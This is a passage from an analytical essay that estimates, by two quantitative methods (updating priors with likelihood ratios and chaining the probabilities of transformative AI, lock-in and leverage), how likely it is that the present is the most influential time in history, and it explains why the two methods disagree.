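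He also gave a new reason to think the next five to ten years are special. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This partly fixes a weakness in his earlier argument from economic growth, which gave no reason to single out our century from others in the next few thousand years. The new argument suggests when AI is likely to improve fastest, but people living then might still be unable to steer the result.

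### Starting from a prior

The table applies three likelihood ratios to four of the published priors.

| Prior | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 40 | 5% | 20% | 72% |

In the bottom right cell, for example, odds of 1 to 39 become 100 to 39, a probability of 72%. Multiplying the probability directly by 100 would give an impossible 250%.

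The choice of prior matters far more than the choice of ratio, because the priors differ by a factor of 2.5 million and the ratios by a factor of 50. The ratios on the left are also easier to defend. In the first illustration, weighing a present hinge against a stall and the other alternatives gave a ratio of about 2 for today's AI evidence. Only someone who had been quite sure that AI would stall could justify a ratio near 10, and almost nobody had grounds for 100.

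The four priors are still for different claims, so the rows are not competing estimates of the same thing. The first row also omits the enormous update from learning that we live early in history.

Someone who can't decide between the priors could average them, as Ord pointed out to MacAskill. With 90% of the weight on 1 in 100,000 and 10% on 1 in 40, the average is 0.25%, nearly all of it from Ord's prior. Updating by a likelihood ratio of 10 raises this to 2.4%. Strictly, Ord's prior should be adjusted before averaging, because it is the chance of a pivotal event, not the chance that a century is the most influential. If such an event has a one in five chance of making its century the most influential, the average falls to 0.05% and the updated figure to 0.5%. Both results are far above the 0.01% that the same update gives with the 1 in 100,000 prior alone, so even modest doubt about a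 very low prior can raise the result substantially.

### Following the chain from AI to leverage

The second method needs no prior over all of history. It starts with this century and asks how likely each step is, given the ones before:

P(hinge now) = P(transformative AI this century) × P(lock-in, if transformative AI comes) × P(people now have the most leverage, if both happen) + P(hinge now for reasons other than AI)

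The lowest serious value for the first factor comes from a forecast that deliberately ignores what AI can do. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what we should expect if we knew only how long and how hard people had tried to build it, and that they had not yet succeeded. The field began in 1956, so by 2021 they had failed for 65 years. If an attempt has failed for n years, Laplace's rule of succession gives this chance of success in the next m:

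m / (n + m + 1)

The estimated probability of success in the 15 years to 2036 is 15/81, or 19%. If people had been trying for 5,000 years, it would be 0.3%. A short record of failure is therefore weak evidence against success in the next few decades.

Davidson's versions of this method are more cautious. Epoch AI explains that he defined a "trial" in three ways, measuring effort in years, researchers' time, or computing power. Researchers' time and computing power have grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made, even if we start counting at the dawn of civilisation. Open Philanthropy's summary gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

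Forecasters who do look at AI give much higher figures. Karnofsky's was about two-thirds by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The chance of transformative AI may be higher still, because it could arrive without meeting the institute's demanding definition of AGI. The experts' median answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but on average the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans by 2040. For someone with short timelines today, 95% by 2100 is a reasonable figure, with the other 5% covering everything that might delay transformative AI beyond then.

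The other two factors have much weaker support. The probabilities of Karnofsky's last two steps multiply to 25%, but they concern whether a stable civilisation becomes possible, and lock-in also requires someone to bring it about. MacAskill's estimate that the spread of possible futures will narrow by a third this century could mean a one in three chance of complete lock-in or something much milder. He also said in his 80,000 Hours interview that Davidson gives only an even chance that automated AI research would keep accelerating through better software alone, which makes the fastest route to lock-in less certain. The table uses 5%, 20% and 50% for lock-in. Its figures for leverage, 10%, 30% and 60%, are guesses because there is no published estimate. The table leaves out reasons other than AI for thinking the present is a hinge.

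| Transformative AI this century | Low: 5% × 10% | Middle: 20% × 30% | High: 50% × 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Davidson) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 67% (Karnofsky) | 0.3% | 4% | 20% |
| 80% (2026 panel) | 0.4% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 95% (short timelines) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 28.5% |

The probability of a present hinge is 4.75 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, whichever column you use, and 60 times as high in the right column as in the left. The bottom row alone runs from a figure within MacAskill's range to one within Karnofsky's, so two people could agree completely about when AI will arrive and still disagree about the hinge as much as MacAskill and Karnofsky did.

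Further evidence that AI is coming can hardly change the answer for someone already at 95%. Complete certainty would raise the middle answer only from 5.7% to 6%, whereas doubling the chance of leverage to 60% would raise it to 11.4%. The factor of 4.75 depends on where we start. Moving to 95% multiplies the answer by 19 if we start from Davidson's lowest estimate (5%), but by only 2.7 if we start from his highest (35%).

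Reasons other than AI for thinking the present is a hinge reduce the effect further. If they add one percentage point, the middle answers become 2.2% at the top and 6.7% at the bottom, so the better AI forecast only triples the total.

So far, the lock-in and leverage figures have stayed the same for every AI forecast, but the evidence that makes someone expect AI sooner could change them too. If rapid progress also makes a runaway lead more likely, lock-in might rise from 20% to 30%, and the bottom middle figure would become 8.6%, seven times the top one. If instead the progress attracts so many people and so much money that the chance of high leverage drops from 30% to 20%, the bottom middle figure would be 3.8%, about three times the top one. With both changes, it would stay at 5.7%. It's therefore risky to take the first factor from a recent forecast and the others from an essay written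 in 2021.

### A nearer date

Much of the public argument about AI timelines is over whether AI will arrive around 2030 or around 2050. For the claim that this *century* is the hinge, the answer makes little difference. A simple model makes the point. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and an even chance of arriving within m years, its chance of arriving within T years is:

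1 − 2^(−T/m)

The table counts from the end of 2026 and uses the middle values for lock-in and leverage. It assumes that if AI makes some period the hinge, that period is the decade when transformative AI arrives.

| Median date | AI within ten years | AI by 2100 | Hinge within ten years | Hinge this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 25% | 88% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 2030 | 82% | Nearly 100% | 4.9% | 6% |

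Moving the median from 2050 to 2030 raises the century's chance by about an eighth and more than triples the decade's.

Recent changes in forecasts are smaller than that. Wiblin concluded in July that evidence from the first half of 2026 had brought his AGI timelines forward by about a year. Early in the year, two authors at the AI Futures Project moved their median dates for automated coding forward by about a year and a half. They define automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the simple model, moving the median from 2031 to 2030 raises the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 75% to 82% but hardly changes the chance by 2100, so news of this size can't be a strong reason to change one's mind about the century.

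Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates when well-informed people still disagree this much. Someone who gives equal weight to the table's two medians would put the chance of transformative AI at 54% within ten years and 94% by 2100. The disagreement among experts therefore makes it very uncertain whether transformative AI will arrive within a decade, but barely affects the chance that it will arrive this century.

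The relevant period depends on who is asking. MacAskill's chapter takes "now" to mean our own lifetimes, because he wants to know whether to act or to pass resources on to later generations. Most people who are 30 today will still be alive in 2050, so 2036 and 2050 are nearly equivalent for that purpose. A foundation deciding whether to spend its money by 2036 needs the figure for the decade, and should also allow for the possibility that the best opportunities will come some years before transformative AI.

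### Why the two methods disagree

Someone with short timelines and middle values for the other steps gets a 5.7% chance of a present hinge from the chain. If they instead start from MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 and use a likelihood ratio of 10, they get 0.01%, which is 570 times lower.

The gap comes mostly from knowledge of the date, which the prior of 1 in 100,000 leaves out. Anyone who estimates the chance of transformative AI this century already knows that computers exist, that people live on one planet and that nobody has yet locked anything in, so the chain includes the fact that we live early.

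The methods agree if both start from the same knowledge. Davidson's 20% includes the date but not AI's achievements, so the chain's middle figure of 1.2% can serve as a prior. Moving from 20% to 95% means that the evidence multiplies the odds of transformative AI by 76. If the hinge is now because of AI, transformative AI is certain to come this century. If the hinge isn't now, it still has a 19% chance of coming. The evidence is 76 times as likely if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't, so the ratio for the hinge is:

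76 / (0.19 × 76 + 0.81 × 1) = 5

That raises 1.2% to 5.7%, the same result as the chain. Even infinitely strong evidence that AI is coming would give a ratio of only 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The same kind of limit applies whenever AI could arrive on schedule without making this time the hinge.

MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1% also takes our early date into account. Multiplying its odds by 5 gives 0.5% to 4.8%, not far from the chain's low and middle estimates for short timelines. The match depends partly on the guesses for lock-in and leverage. His 2019 range may already have included some of the evidence about AI, and if so, a ratio of 5 is too high. But once both methods include the date, the disagreement shrinks from a factor of hundreds to a factor of about ten.

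Applying a likelihood ratio for AI progress to the chain's result would count that progress twice, because it is already the reason for the chain's 95% input. A ratio of 10, for example, would wrongly raise the result from 5.7% to 38%. Raising the 5.7% because we live early or because the economy is growing fast would also double-count evidence.

MacAskill's suspicion of any argument that makes our own time special still applies to the chain, since people choose its numbers and may choose them badly. If we give a 50% chance that our judgements about lock-in and leverage are worthless, and fall back on 0.1% in that case, the estimate drops from 5.7% to 2.9%. Such doubts lower the estimate only in proportion to their strength. Even complete distrust of the chain would lower it only to 0.1%, which is still ten times the first method's 0.01%.
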